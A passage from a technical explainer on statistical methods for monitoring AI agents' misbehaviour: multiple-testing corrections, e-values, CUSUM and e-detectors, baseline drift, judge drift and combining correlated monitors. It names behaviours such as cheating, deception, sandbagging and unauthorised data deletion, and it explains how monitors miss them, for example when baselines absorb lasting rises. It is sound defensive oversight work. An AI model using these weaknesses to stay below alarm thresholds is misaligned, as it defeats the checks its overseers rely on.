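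Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate under any correlation, but they are stricter than necessary when metrics move together. With 20 perfectly correlated metrics, Bonferroni's family-wise error rate would be 0.25% instead of the intended 5%. With 20 independent metrics, Bonferroni is only slightly too strict, since its cut-off is 0.0025 and the exact one is 0.00256.

Resampling can recover some of the power lost to correlation. The FDA describes methods that use the observed data to estimate how test results would vary if there were no effect. A monitoring team could build simulated weeks by drawing whole transcripts at random from baseline weeks, which keeps the flags from all 20 monitors together. It would record the smallest of the 20 p-values in each simulated week, then set the cut-off so that this minimum falls below it in only 5% of them. The FDA warns that these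 methods usually require large samples and rest on assumptions that are hard to verify. For monitoring, the main assumption is that the baseline weeks still represent normal traffic.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a small p-value on an unchanged metric does not make small p-values on the other metrics less likely. Wang and Ramdas give the example of one-sided tests on positively correlated, normally distributed measurements. P-values that share a calibration set also meet this condition. Under arbitrary dependence, the limit on the false discovery rate rises by the factor of 3.6, from 5% to 18%. Benjamini-Yekutieli divides its thresholds by that factor to keep the limit at 5%.

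Behavioural metrics mostly have positive dependence, as with the agent that cheats and then hides it. Negative dependence can arise when a company's classifier must assign each suspicious transcript to a single category, because a case counted as deception then can't also count as reward hacking. Without such a rule, Benjamini-Hochberg is a reasonable default for deciding when to open inquiries. In the example, switching to Benjamini-Yekutieli would remove three of its four alarms to guard against a kind of dependence that may not be present.

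### E-values

Using e-values can limit the false discovery rate under any dependence between the metrics, without the factor of 3.6. An **e-value** is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most one when nothing has changed. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet that something has changed, at odds that give the bettor no advantage if nothing has. In that case, the probability of a payout of $20 or more is at most 1/20, because otherwise the average payout would exceed $1. For the same reason, 1 divided by an e-value is a valid p-value.

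A likelihood ratio between two specific possibilities is an e-value. Suppose reviewers confirm an average of four cases of a behaviour a week, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events. To check whether the average has doubled, the company calculates how many times more probable the week's count would be if the average were eight than if it were still four. For n cases, this ratio is 2^n/54.6, so a week with 12 cases gives an e-value of 75.

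Wang and Ramdas's e-Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk), and raises alarms for the first k metrics. With 20 metrics (K = 20) and a 5% limit (α = 0.05), a single alarm requires an e-value of at least 400, two alarms require at least 200 each, three about 133 each, and four 100 each.

Dependence between the metrics does not matter because the proof only adds up averages, and the average of a sum is the same however its terms are correlated. If the procedure reports R metrics, each of them has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false alarm adds 1/R to the false share V/R, so that share is at most the sum of αE/K over all the unchanged metrics. The e-value of each unchanged metric averages at most one, so the false discovery rate is at most α times the fraction of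 metrics that are unchanged.

The procedure's disadvantage is lower power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting a real change. In the Poisson example, a lone metric needs 15 confirmed cases to reach an e-value of 400, but only 12 to bring its p-value below Bonferroni's 0.0025. Converting existing p-values into e-values works even less well. One valid formula, 1/√p − 1, turns the smallest p-value in the table, 0.0004, into an e-value of 49, and the e-value procedure then reports none of the 20 behaviours.

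*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the e-BH procedure often achieves a false discovery rate far below its target, which reduces its power. It loses less power when e-values come directly from the data. Wang and Ramdas simulated a search for profitable investments among 500 candidates, about a quarter of them profitable, with up to 50 observations each. On average, e-BH found 73.2, compared with 75.3 for Benjamini-Hochberg and 70.4 for Benjamini-Yekutieli. With only ten observations each, they found 47.3, 48.7 and 38.4 respectively. Benjamini-Hochberg had no theoretical guarantee in these simulations because earlier results influenced when later tests stopped.

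If a company knows how its e-values are distributed in quiet weeks, it can multiply them by a boosting factor and keep the guarantee. Wang and Ramdas report that factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in simplified settings. For a single weekly batch of positively dependent p-values, ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg is still better. E-values are more useful when the dependence is unknown or when evidence accumulates over time. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) covers the second case.

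### Giving severe behaviours more of the error budget

None of these procedures requires equal treatment of the metrics. The FDA allows a weighted Bonferroni procedure in which each outcome gets its own share of α, as long as the shares add up to the total and the company fixes them before the trial. It suggests basing the shares on clinical importance and the likelihood of success.

Suppose four of the 20 behaviours are severe, and the company gives them 80% of its 5% budget. Each severe metric then has a level of 1%, and each of the other 16 has a level of 0.0625%. If the p-value of 0.009 in the table belongs to unauthorised deletion of data, a severe behaviour, it now raises an alarm, which it would not have done under the equal division. The p-value of 0.0004 still raises an alarm even if its behaviour is minor.

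The e-value procedure multiplies each e-value by a weight, and the weights add up to K. The same division gives each severe metric a weight of 4 and each of the others 0.25. A severe metric can then raise an alarm on its own at an e-value of 100, while a minor one needs 1,600. Wang and Ramdas prove that the guarantee still holds, although the false discovery rate still counts false alarms about minor and severe behaviours equally.

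Another way to prioritise metrics is to test them in a fixed sequence. The analyst tests the most important metric at the full 5% and goes on to the next only if the previous result was significant. This limits the family-wise error rate without dividing α among the metrics, but it is a poor way to prioritise unrelated behaviours. The rate of severe misconduct is usually stable, so a test placed first in the sequence would usually find no significant change, and the analyst would have to stop before testing anything else. In the FDA's example, the first p-value is 0.59, so the second result cannot count as significant even though its p-value is 0.001.

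A fixed sequence works better when a later question makes sense only after an earlier one. A company could test whether unauthorised actions of all kinds have become more common, and test deletions only if they have. This could still miss a rise in deletions too small to show in the total. The FDA also describes graphical methods, which give each test its own share of α and pass that share to other tests if the result is significant, so a non-significant result on the first metric does not prevent the company from detecting changes in the others.

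### When new tests keep arriving

All of this assumes the company knows how many tests it will run. In practice, it adds metrics in response to incidents, new models and new uses. Online procedures set each test's significance level when the test is added, without requiring the number of later tests in advance.

The simplest such procedure is LOND, which Xu and Ramdas describe. The analyst chooses a series of shares γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on that add up to at most one. Test t then has the level

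α_t = α × γ_t × (number of earlier alarms + 1)

With shares of 1/(t(t + 1)) and a 5% limit, the first test has a level of 2.5%. The tenth has a level of 0.045% if there have been no alarms and 0.18% if there have been three. Earlier alarms raise the level because the false discovery rate permits more false alarms when there are more alarms in total.

LOND requires independent or positively dependent p-values. A variant, r-LOND, allows arbitrary dependence but typically divides the levels by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Xu and Ramdas avoid this division with e-LOND, which keeps the LOND levels and raises an alarm when the e-value is at least 1/α_t. In the example, the tenth test would require an e-value of 2,200 after no alarms and 550 after three. In their simulations, e-LOND made more discoveries than r-LOND.

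Other procedures treat α as a budget. In alpha-investing, each test uses part of the budget and each discovery restores some of it (*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, 2015). LORD uses a similar idea. SAFFRON uses none of the budget on tests with small p-values, and it can find more when many real changes give strong signals (*Online multiple hypothesis testing*, 2022). The original false discovery rate guarantees for LORD and SAFFRON require independent p-values, but *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them to positive dependence among nearby tests. *e-GAI* (2025) combines the alpha-investing approach with e-values to allow more general dependence.

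Online procedures suit tests that arise occasionally. Testing twenty metrics every week means 1,040 tests a year. Even if the shares decline slowly, in proportion to t^(−1.1), the last test of a year without alarms would have a LOND significance level of about 0.000002.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, applied an online rule to posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Their data cover 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. For the monitoring, software learned 64 features of the posts, such as relying on ChatGPT as a therapist. One test checked whether the current features still described new posts about as well as old ones. An alarm led to retraining, and the retrained features needed a new test, so the number of tests was not known in advance.

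The researchers adapted e-LOND to set the levels of these tests, keeping the expected proportion of unnecessary retraining alarms to at most 10%. Each new test followed an alarm, so the increase in level for earlier alarms almost offset the decline in each successive test's share of the 10%. The level was 0.0095 for the first test and would have been 0.0082 for the fourth. The procedure raised three retraining alarms over the three years. The guarantee depends on the researchers' choice to allow a 5% increase in error before counting it as evidence of change. They allowed this because learned features naturally fit old posts better than new ones.

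For alarms about particular features, Dai and colleagues divided a 10% family-wise error rate equally among the features tracked. This correction delayed the alarms. The test for reliance on ChatGPT as a therapist began on 24 April 2024 and raised an alarm on 20 October when only that feature was tracked. Correcting for ten features delayed the alarm to 14 November, and correcting for 64 delayed it to 17 December. The delay was longer for a weaker feature, medical and psychological advice. A test started in September 2023 raised an alarm on 19 December 2024 without correction and on 30 May 2025 with correction for 64 features.

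The correction delays strong trends less because this kind of evidence multiplies. A single test needs its bet to grow tenfold, while each of 64 tests needs 640-fold growth, which takes 2.8 times as long at a steady growth rate. The quality of the features mattered more than the correction. Tests that used the therapy features learned in March 2023 never raised an alarm, even without correction. The researchers chose which features to test in hindsight, so the dates show how quickly the method could confirm a known concern. A team working at the time might not have chosen to track that concern.

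### Does correction hide real harm?

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, so it also delays or suppresses some true alarms. In *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a presentation on drug trials, Benda (2017) calls correction "counterproductive" when many tests are used to flag potential risks, and adds that a lack of proof of harm does not prove that harm is absent. The FDA's guidance applies correction to safety outcomes that a company tests formally, but does not cover other safety analyses.

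Correcting for multiple tests can greatly reduce the chance of detecting a real rise in misbehaviour. Suppose the rise is three times the standard deviation of its weekly measurement, and the measurement's chance variation follows a normal distribution. An uncorrected test at the 5% level detects the rise in 91% of cases. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among 20 metrics, lowers that to 58%. The company would therefore be less likely to notice unauthorised deletion because it also monitors 19 other behaviours, some of them perhaps trivial.

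Elkan's cost rule gives a more precise argument for leaving severe metrics uncorrected, because the rule does not depend on the number of other metrics. If an inquiry into a possible deletion takes a day and a missed deletion could destroy a customer's records, the same evidence should prompt an inquiry whether the company tracks two behaviours or 200. The argument fails when the harm from one false alarm depends on how many others there are, as it does when false alarms compete for the same investigators or, as Axelsson feared, lead staff to ignore alarms.

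Weighting removes much of the objection. If the four severe metrics share 80% of the budget, each detects the same rise in 75% of cases, while the detection rate for each of the other 16 falls to 41%. A single severe metric given 80% of the budget detects the rise in 89% of cases, almost as often as with no correction. The benefit shrinks as the company labels more behaviours severe, and disappears if it labels all 20 that way.

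The company can also raise the family-wise limit above 5%, since nothing about monitoring makes 5% the right figure. Testing the four severe metrics at 5% each is the same as a Bonferroni procedure with a family-wise limit of 20% for those four. It would produce about ten false alarms on average in a year with no real change in behaviour, which is acceptable if each one takes a day to investigate but probably not if each one shuts down the system.

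## Watching many behaviours over time

A weekly test uses only that week's data. If a behaviour becomes moderately more common and stays that way, each week's data may look too ordinary to trigger an alarm, even though several such weeks together would be strong evidence. Methods that add up evidence across weeks can detect the change sooner. But the company will check the running total every week and act when it looks high, so the error guarantees must hold even though the data determine when the company acts.

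### Average run length and detection delay

Any test repeated at a fixed level eventually gives a false alarm, and a stricter level only delays it. For a test run weekly at the 5% level, with independent weeks and no real change, the chance of no false alarm in n weeks is 0.95^n. This is 7% after a year and approaches zero as n grows.

Testing more often makes the first false alarm come sooner. Many teams use an automated judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs, and check it against human labels by repeating a 5% test after every new observation. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran this check on data in which nothing had changed and got a false alarm in 75% of runs. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five common purpose-built detectors on data without drift, and several also raised frequent alarms. The population stability index raised them almost constantly when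 each batch had fewer than about 200 samples.

A false alarm is certain in the long run, so it is useful to measure how long one takes to occur. The **average run length** is the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. For independent weekly tests, it is 1 divided by the significance level, or 20 weeks at 5%. The **detection delay** is the expected time from a real change to the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both.

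Reported detection delays can make a strict threshold look better than it is. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, notes that averaging the delay over detected changes leaves out the changes that the detector missed.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The methods come from factory quality control. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, begin their history with Walter Shewhart, whose charts raise an alarm when the latest observation falls outside set limits. These charts are easy to run but slow to detect small changes. E. S. Page later proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which carries evidence forward:

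W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ln(f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n))), starting from W_0 = 0

Here x_n is the latest observation, f₀(x_n) is its probability at baseline, and f₁(x_n) is its probability after the change the monitor is meant to detect. The alarm sounds when W_n reaches a threshold b.

Take again the behaviour for which reviewers confirm an average of four cases a week, and suppose the company fears a rise to eight. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, each week adds the count times ln 2, minus 4, and the sum never falls below zero. Four weeks might look like this:

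| Week | Confirmed cases | Week's contribution | CUSUM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | +2.24 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 7 | +0.85 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 10 | +2.93 | 6.02 |

With a threshold of b, the average run length is at least e^b weeks, so a threshold of ln 520, or 6.25, guarantees an average of at least 520 weeks, or ten years, between a fresh start and a false alarm. The sum in week 4 is just below that threshold, and seven more cases in week 5 would take it over. A rule based on each week's count alone would require 12 cases to give the same guarantee, so none of these weeks would have raised an alarm under it.

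At the baseline rate, the sum loses 1.23 in an average week before the floor at zero applies. At eight cases a week, it gains 1.55 and reaches 6.25 after about five weeks, compared with about nine weeks for the one-week rule. Without the floor, a year at the baseline rate would push the sum down to about −64, and it would then take 41 weeks at eight cases a week to return to zero.

Making the guaranteed run length ten times longer raises the threshold by 2.3, which adds only about a week and a half of delay. Halme and Koivunen state that, in theory, no method can have a delay much shorter than the logarithm of the run length, divided by the average gain per observation after the change, when run lengths are long.

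The choice of feared rate matters more. If the true rate rises to six a week, the sum grows by only 0.16 a week on average, and if the true rate is below about 5.8, the sum tends to fall. A company that cares about smaller rises should run a second CUSUM designed for them. When one cause produces many cases, the company should also count them as one incident instead of counting each transcript. If a broken tool leads an agent to make the same unauthorised change 20 times in a week, counting each change separately would violate the Poisson assumption, and those 20 cases alone would set off the alarm.

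### E-processes and e-detectors

A rule with a long average run length can still often raise false alarms early. A rule that raises a false alarm in the first week half the time, and otherwise waits 1,039 weeks, would be impractical even though its average run length is 520 weeks.

An **e-process** gives much stronger protection. It is an e-value updated over time, whose average is at most one when nothing has changed, whatever rule the company uses to decide when to stop. The company can build one by multiplying the weekly likelihood ratios together, like a bettor who starts with one dollar and stakes the full amount again each week. For the four counts above, the dollar grows to $242. If the company raises an alarm when the total reaches 20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if it checks the total every day and never stops monitoring.

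The product is slow to detect late changes because it has no lower limit. After a quiet year it has shrunk by a factor of about e^64, and it needs the same 41 weeks to recover. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) reports a related weakness in its own e-process monitor, which can be too slow to raise an alarm when a change follows a long stable period.

The company can reduce the problem by dividing the initial dollar among bets that start in different weeks. If the bet starting in week j gets 1/(j(j + 1)) of the dollar, the shares add up to one dollar and the guarantee still holds. If a change happens in week 53, the bet starting that week has only 1/2,862 of a dollar, which adds about five weeks to the delay. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that with this kind of protection, the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

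Their alternative, the **e-detector**, stakes a whole new dollar every week. Its average at any stopping time is at most the expected number of weeks elapsed, instead of at most one. The simplest version, named after Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts, is

R_n = (R_(n−1) + 1) × f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n), starting from R_0 = 0

The four counts give Shiryaev-Roberts values of 0.59, 14.9, 37.2 and 717. With a threshold of 520, this detector raises an alarm in week 4. CUSUM does not, because it uses only the best starting week and reaches 412 (e^6.02). The Shiryaev-Roberts detector adds the evidence from every possible starting week, so Shin and colleagues recommend it when both would use the same guaranteed threshold.

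The detector's value at a false alarm is at least 520, and the average of that value is at most the average number of weeks elapsed. The average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 520 weeks, which is the run-length guarantee.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors also limit early false alarms, which a target for average run length alone would permit. Whatever rule decides when monitoring stops, the chance of a false alarm before then is at most the expected monitoring time divided by the alarm threshold. With time counted in weeks, a threshold of 520 therefore allows at most a 0.2% chance of a false alarm in the first week and 10% in the first year.

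| When nothing has changed | E-process | E-detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average value at a time chosen from the data | At most 1 | At most the expected weeks elapsed |
| Chance of a false alarm with threshold b | At most 1/b, over all time | At most the expected weeks divided by b |
| Average run length with threshold b above 1 | Infinite | At least b |

An e-process suits an alarm that would shut a system down, where a company may want to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. For most behavioural metrics, an e-detector is more practical because its detection delay does not grow with the length of the quiet period before a change. Ramdas gives a version that allocates the error budget by samples collected rather than calendar weeks, which would suit a behaviour that reviewers check only in some weeks.

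### False discoveries at the first alarm

With 20 metrics, the company will want to know what share of the behaviours it reports as changed have really changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that any procedure with a finite average run length has, in the worst case, a false discovery rate of 100% at its first alarm. The worst case is a system in which nothing ever changes. A finite average run length means the procedure will still raise an alarm eventually, and every behaviour it names will be a false discovery. This is true even if the first alarm takes 10,000 weeks on average.

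The proof shows that if a monitoring method is certain to raise an alarm eventually, a company using it cannot guarantee that at most 10% of the behaviours named at the first alarm will be false alarms, however long that alarm takes to arrive.

Controlling the false discovery rate at each fixed date does not control it at the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 data streams over 400 periods with no changes, and applied Benjamini-Hochberg to CUSUM p-values in every period. The false discovery rate was about 5% on any date picked in advance but 91% at the first alarm, because the small chances of a false alarm in each of the 400 periods had added up. Even when half the streams really changed at period 101, an average of 62% of the streams flagged at the first alarm were false discoveries, mostly because the alarm often came before the change.

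The proposed remedy is to measure **error over patience**, which is the false discovery rate at the moment of stopping divided by the expected monitoring time, in the worst case over all stopping rules and all patterns of change. If this ratio is at most α, a company that expects to monitor for at most B weeks has a false discovery rate of at most αB, even if it stops at the first alarm.

Suppose the company monitors its 20 metrics for 52 weeks and accepts a 10% false discovery rate. It keeps one e-detector per metric and applies the e-value form of Benjamini-Hochberg every week at level 0.10/52, or about 0.0019. This level also guarantees an average run length of at least 520 weeks when nothing changes. To flag r behaviours, each of their detectors must have reached at least 20 × 52/(0.10r), or 10,400/r. The threshold for each detector is therefore 10,400 for one behaviour, 5,200 for two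 and 2,600 for four.

The proof is the same as for e-values, except that the detector for an unchanged metric has an expected value of at most the expected monitoring time, rather than at most one. The false discovery rate is therefore at most α times the expected monitoring time.

The value of 717 in the example would be enough to name its behaviour only if at least 14 others were about as high. If only one behaviour doubles, monitoring 20 metrics instead of one adds ln 20 to the logarithm of the threshold, which delays detection by about two weeks. In the simulation with 100 streams, the method gave a false alarm in 3% of runs without changes, compared with 97% for separate charts that ignored the number of streams. This protection added little delay when 50 streams changed. The method took 77 periods on average to name 80% of them, compared with 68 for the separate charts.

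The guarantee allows a 20% false discovery rate if the company monitors for two years at the same level, and after ten years it no longer limits the rate at all. It also allows false discoveries to come sooner when some alarms are true. If three behaviours have really changed, the guaranteed average time to the first false discovery drops from 520 weeks to 130, because one false discovery among four means only 25% are false. For severe behaviours, the company can require the full 10,400 every time, which keeps the average at 520 weeks or more regardless of what else has changed.

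If the company reports only on dates set in advance, it can use lower thresholds earlier in the year. Dividing each detector's value by the number of weeks elapsed limits the false discovery rate on any such date. For a 10% limit, the threshold in week 10 is 2,000/r. The company must keep to the schedule, because the limit is not guaranteed for a report issued early in response to an alarming number.

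### One alarm for all the metrics

A global alarm signals that something has changed without naming the behaviour. It can sound sooner than an alarm that names one because it combines moderate evidence from several metrics. In the example, the company could raise a global alarm whenever the average of its 20 detectors reaches 520. This alarm has the same run-length guarantee and never sounds after the first behaviour is named, since four detectors at 2,600 already bring the average to 520.

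Halme and Koivunen describe a simple alternative that adds the CUSUMs of all the streams and compares the total with one threshold. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested it on 50 streams, with every method set to an average run length of about 1,000 periods. When 25 streams shifted slightly, the summed CUSUM raised an alarm after 8 periods, while their procedure for naming the changed streams took 27. When only five shifted, the delays were 37 and 44 periods. A global alarm therefore saves the most time when a change, such as a faulty model update, affects many behaviours.

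Naming a behaviour that has changed needs more evidence because the other metrics can't supply it. Suppose cheating, deception and sandbagging have all become more common, and the company wants to know whether unauthorised deletion has too. If the streams are independent, the first three would look the same whether or not deletion had changed, so the company can only find out from the deletion data.

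Hotelling's T-squared chart is the classic global alarm for correlated measurements. It computes

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is the list of this week's rates, m is the list of their baseline averages and S is the table of their baseline variances and covariances. This is a squared distance from the baseline that allows for how the metrics usually move together. Like a Shewhart chart, it uses only the latest week. A multivariate exponentially weighted moving-average chart applies the same distance to a running average, in which each week counts for, say, a quarter as much again as the week before. It detects small lasting shifts sooner.

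Neither chart is well suited to detecting misconduct. Suppose the weekly rates of cheating and deception have a correlation of 0.8. If both rise by two standard deviations, T² is only 4.4, below the usual 5% cut-off of 6.0 for two normally distributed metrics. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, T² is 40. The chart is most sensitive to departures from the usual correlation, while the company worries most about a joint rise. It also raises alarms when behaviour improves. With 20 metrics, it needs 210 variances and covariances, which the company cannot estimate usefully from a few months of weekly data.

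A global alarm is most useful for starting a broad inquiry, with the stricter naming procedure running alongside it. The company should check how early the global alarm tends to give false alarms. In the simulation with 25 small shifts, two global methods with nearly the same average run length as the naming procedure gave a false alarm before period 101 in about 9% of runs, compared with 3% for the naming procedure.

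### What moves a baseline

All these methods measure departures from a baseline, which can move even if the AI system behaves no worse. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists several causes: different prompts, new groups of users, changes in the documents a model can search, and model updates.

New users can raise a behaviour's overall rate even if the system treats each kind of user as it did before. Suppose 20% of transcripts come from coding customers, where a behaviour occurs 3 times in 10,000, and the rest come from users for whom it occurs 0.5 times in 10,000. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If the coding share grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 1.5 in 10,000, and confirmed cases rise from four a week to six if reviewers find the same share of cases as before. A CUSUM that isn't adjusted for the mix of users then drifts upward and raises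 a false alarm.

The company can correct for this by changing the expected count. When the traffic implies six cases, it adds the week's count times ln 2 to the CUSUM and subtracts 6 instead of 4. It must calculate the expected count from the traffic and the old group rates, because including the new week's cases would let a real rise increase the baseline. The adjusted CUSUM tests whether the system behaves worse with the same kinds of users. Users as a whole still encounter 50% more cases, so the unadjusted total is worth watching too.

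Separate charts for each group can detect changes that a total would hide. In Li's experiments, a drop in quality confined to one topic never triggered a test that pooled all the topics, while separate tests detected it with the same amount of checking. Splitting each of the 20 metrics among five groups would make 100 streams and add about one week to the time needed to detect a doubling within one group, if that group has as many cases as the original example.

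The baseline is also an estimate. Twelve weeks with 48 confirmed cases average four a week, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.1, the upper 95% confidence limit. If the true rate is five, the run-length guarantee fails. Subtracting 5.1 instead of 4 each week keeps the guarantee valid for any rate up to 5.1, but a rise to eight cases then adds only 0.45 a week instead of 1.55. A full year of baseline data at the same rate would lower the limit to 4.5 and raise the gain to about 1.1.

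### A changed monitor

When a company updates a monitor, the new version may flag more transcripts because it is stricter. Confirmed cases can rise as well, since the monitor determines which transcripts people read. Li's solution is an **anchor set**, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes in the system or its users cannot affect these items, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed.

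Li ran one e-process on the anchors and another on the live stream. If both raise alarms close together, the method attributes the change to the judge. The main test used 200 anchors, with one scored for every five live items. When Li replaced one Gemini model with a newer version as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection took about 500 items, and the method never attributed the change to the system. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new judge was more lenient and the live test checked only for falling scores.

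A stricter judge was a harder test because it made the live system appear worse. When the method waited up to 300 items for the anchors to respond, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 10 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in none on summaries. The method was unreliable with too few anchors. In a test with an artificially harsh judge and 50 anchors scored once every 20 items, it made the same error in 48 of 60 runs on assistant responses.

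For rare misconduct, a random anchor set would contain almost no bad transcripts, so the company would have to add confirmed or constructed cases. It would also need to refresh the labels if its definition of a behaviour changed. When the company makes the update itself, a simpler check is to run the old and new monitors on the same transcripts for a few weeks and compare their flags.

### Setting a new baseline

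The easy way to handle legitimate change is to compare each week with a moving average of recent weeks, but a lasting rise in misconduct then becomes part of the average. With a ten-week window, a jump from four cases a week to eight looks unusual at first, but after ten weeks the baseline is also eight and the evidence stops growing. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves this for Shewhart charts with a moving baseline and explains why it also applies to CUSUM. A fixed baseline avoids the problem but keeps raising alarms about legitimate changes. The paper conjectures that no monitoring method can avoid this trade-off entirely.

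The company can run both a chart with a moving baseline, to detect sudden changes, and one with a fixed baseline, to show how far a behaviour has moved since people last judged its rate acceptable. When the fixed chart raises an alarm, someone should decide whether the new rate is acceptable. The company should change the fixed baseline only when someone can explain the shift.

When a company releases a new model version, it is better to split the same traffic randomly between the old and new versions for a while than to take the first weeks after release as the new baseline. That baseline would treat any misconduct the new model introduces as normal. With a random split, both versions have the same users and the same monitor, so a difference between their rates beyond chance comes from the model. The company can still accept a higher rate from the new model, but it will do so knowingly.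 Small trials are not enough to compare rare behaviours, since 10,000 transcripts would contain about one case at the old rate.

Resetting a chart also discards evidence. If the company in the example released a new model after week 4 and restarted every CUSUM at zero, it would lose a sum of 6.02, when one more ordinary bad week would have triggered an alarm. The company should investigate any high sum before the reset and keep the old chart running on any traffic the old model still serves.

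Restarts also affect the error budget. *What Changed?* (2026) notes that an e-process's guarantee lasts only until the next restart, so a company that wants a lifetime limit of 5% has to divide that 5% among all the restarts. An e-detector's false-alarm allowance already grows with time, so four restarts a year, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm over 13 weeks, add up to the same 10% as one uninterrupted year.

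## Combining correlated signals into one decision

Several monitors often inform the same decision. The company in the example might look for cheating with one language model that reads only what the agent wrote, another that also reads the prompt, and an activation probe. Suppose each has the usual 80% recall and 1% false positive rate. Together they could do far better than any one alone or hardly better, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

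### Any, all or most of the monitors

In the favourable case, the monitors err independently, so a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, and the same holds for false flags on clean transcripts. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the formulas for combining medical tests under this assumption. Each of the company's three monitors misses 20% of cases and falsely flags 1% of clean transcripts. If the company flags a transcript whenever any monitor does, it misses a case only when all three miss it, so recall is 1 − 0.2³. If it requires all three to agree, it flags a clean transcript only when all three are wrong, so the false positive rate is 0.01³.

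| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Any of three | 99.2% | 3% | 0.3% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 0.03% | 23% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.0001% | 98% |

Requiring two flags out of three produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single monitor. Rules like this are weighted sums in which each flag is worth one point, and they differ only in how many points trigger the alarm. A weighted sum can also give more points to a better monitor, or add up the monitors' full scores instead of yes-or-no flags.

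Böttcher and Felder note that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics, while real test results may be correlated. Even a modest correlation undoes most of the table. The chance that two monitors both err on a transcript is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study pairs of language models that judge the same claims.

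Suppose two of the company's monitors have a correlation of 0.3, both in their misses and in their false flags. The chance that both wrongly flag a clean transcript rises from 0.01% to 0.31%, because the second term of the formula is 30 times the first. If the company requires both flags, precision drops from 39% to 2.2%. The correlation does much less harm under the any-monitor rule, where the chance that both monitors miss a case rises from 4% to 8.8% and recall falls from 96% to 91%.

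### The joint likelihood ratio

There is a best possible way to combine the scores. For each transcript, the company would calculate the joint likelihood ratio:

L = P(these scores together | behaviour present) / P(these scores together | behaviour absent)

The Neyman-Pearson lemma on hypothesis tests states that, for a fixed false positive rate, flagging the transcripts with the highest likelihood ratio L gives the highest recall. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* applies the lemma to combined diagnostic tests.

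It holds because flagging a particular combination of scores raises both the false positive rate and recall. The false positive rate rises by the probability of that combination among clean transcripts, and recall rises by its probability among bad transcripts. L is the ratio of the increase in recall to the increase in the false positive rate, so the company should flag the combinations with the highest L until the false positive rate reaches its limit. Any other rule with the same false positive rate leaves out some of these combinations in favour of ones with a lower L, and swapping them back would raise recall.

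The company doesn't need the base rate π to rank transcripts this way. The probability that a transcript contains the behaviour is πL/(πL + 1 − π), which rises with L, so ranking by L gives the same order as ranking by this probability. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* makes this point for patients' risk scores.

Likelihood ratios also show how much a second signal adds. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a signal with a ratio of 100 raises the probability of misbehaviour to about 1%. A second signal with the same ratio and independent errors raises it to about 50%, because the two ratios multiply. If the second signal is an exact copy of the first, the probability stays at 1%. If the signals are partly correlated, the first ratio is multiplied by the second signal's ratio among transcripts the first has already flagged. If that ratio is 3, the probability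 rises to about 3%.

The two monitors with a correlation of 0.3 come very close to this last case. Of the transcripts the first monitor flags, the second also flags 86% of the bad ones and 31% of the clean ones. Its ratio is therefore 2.8, compared with 80 on its own.

Signals that are close to independent are easy to combine, but a second signal still has to carry useful information. *Optimising classification of Parkinson's disease* multiplies the likelihood ratios of its screening tests because their correlations were between −0.03 and 0.07. Adding a sleep questionnaire to a smell test helped little. The false positive rate fell from 3.6% to 3.0% at 80% detection, but rose from 6.4% to 6.7% at 90% detection. The exact joint ratio cannot do worse than the smell test alone, so the rise must come from estimation error or chance.

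### Estimating the ratio from few cases

The ratio L is hard to estimate. Twenty monitors with yes-or-no flags can produce 1,048,576 combinations, and graded scores can produce many more. Clean transcripts are plentiful, but a company that confirms four cases of a behaviour a week has only 208 after a year. Nearly every combination will have no confirmed cases, so the company can't calculate L for those by counting.

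Logistic regression replaces the table of combinations with a formula:

log odds of the behaviour = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b_m s_m

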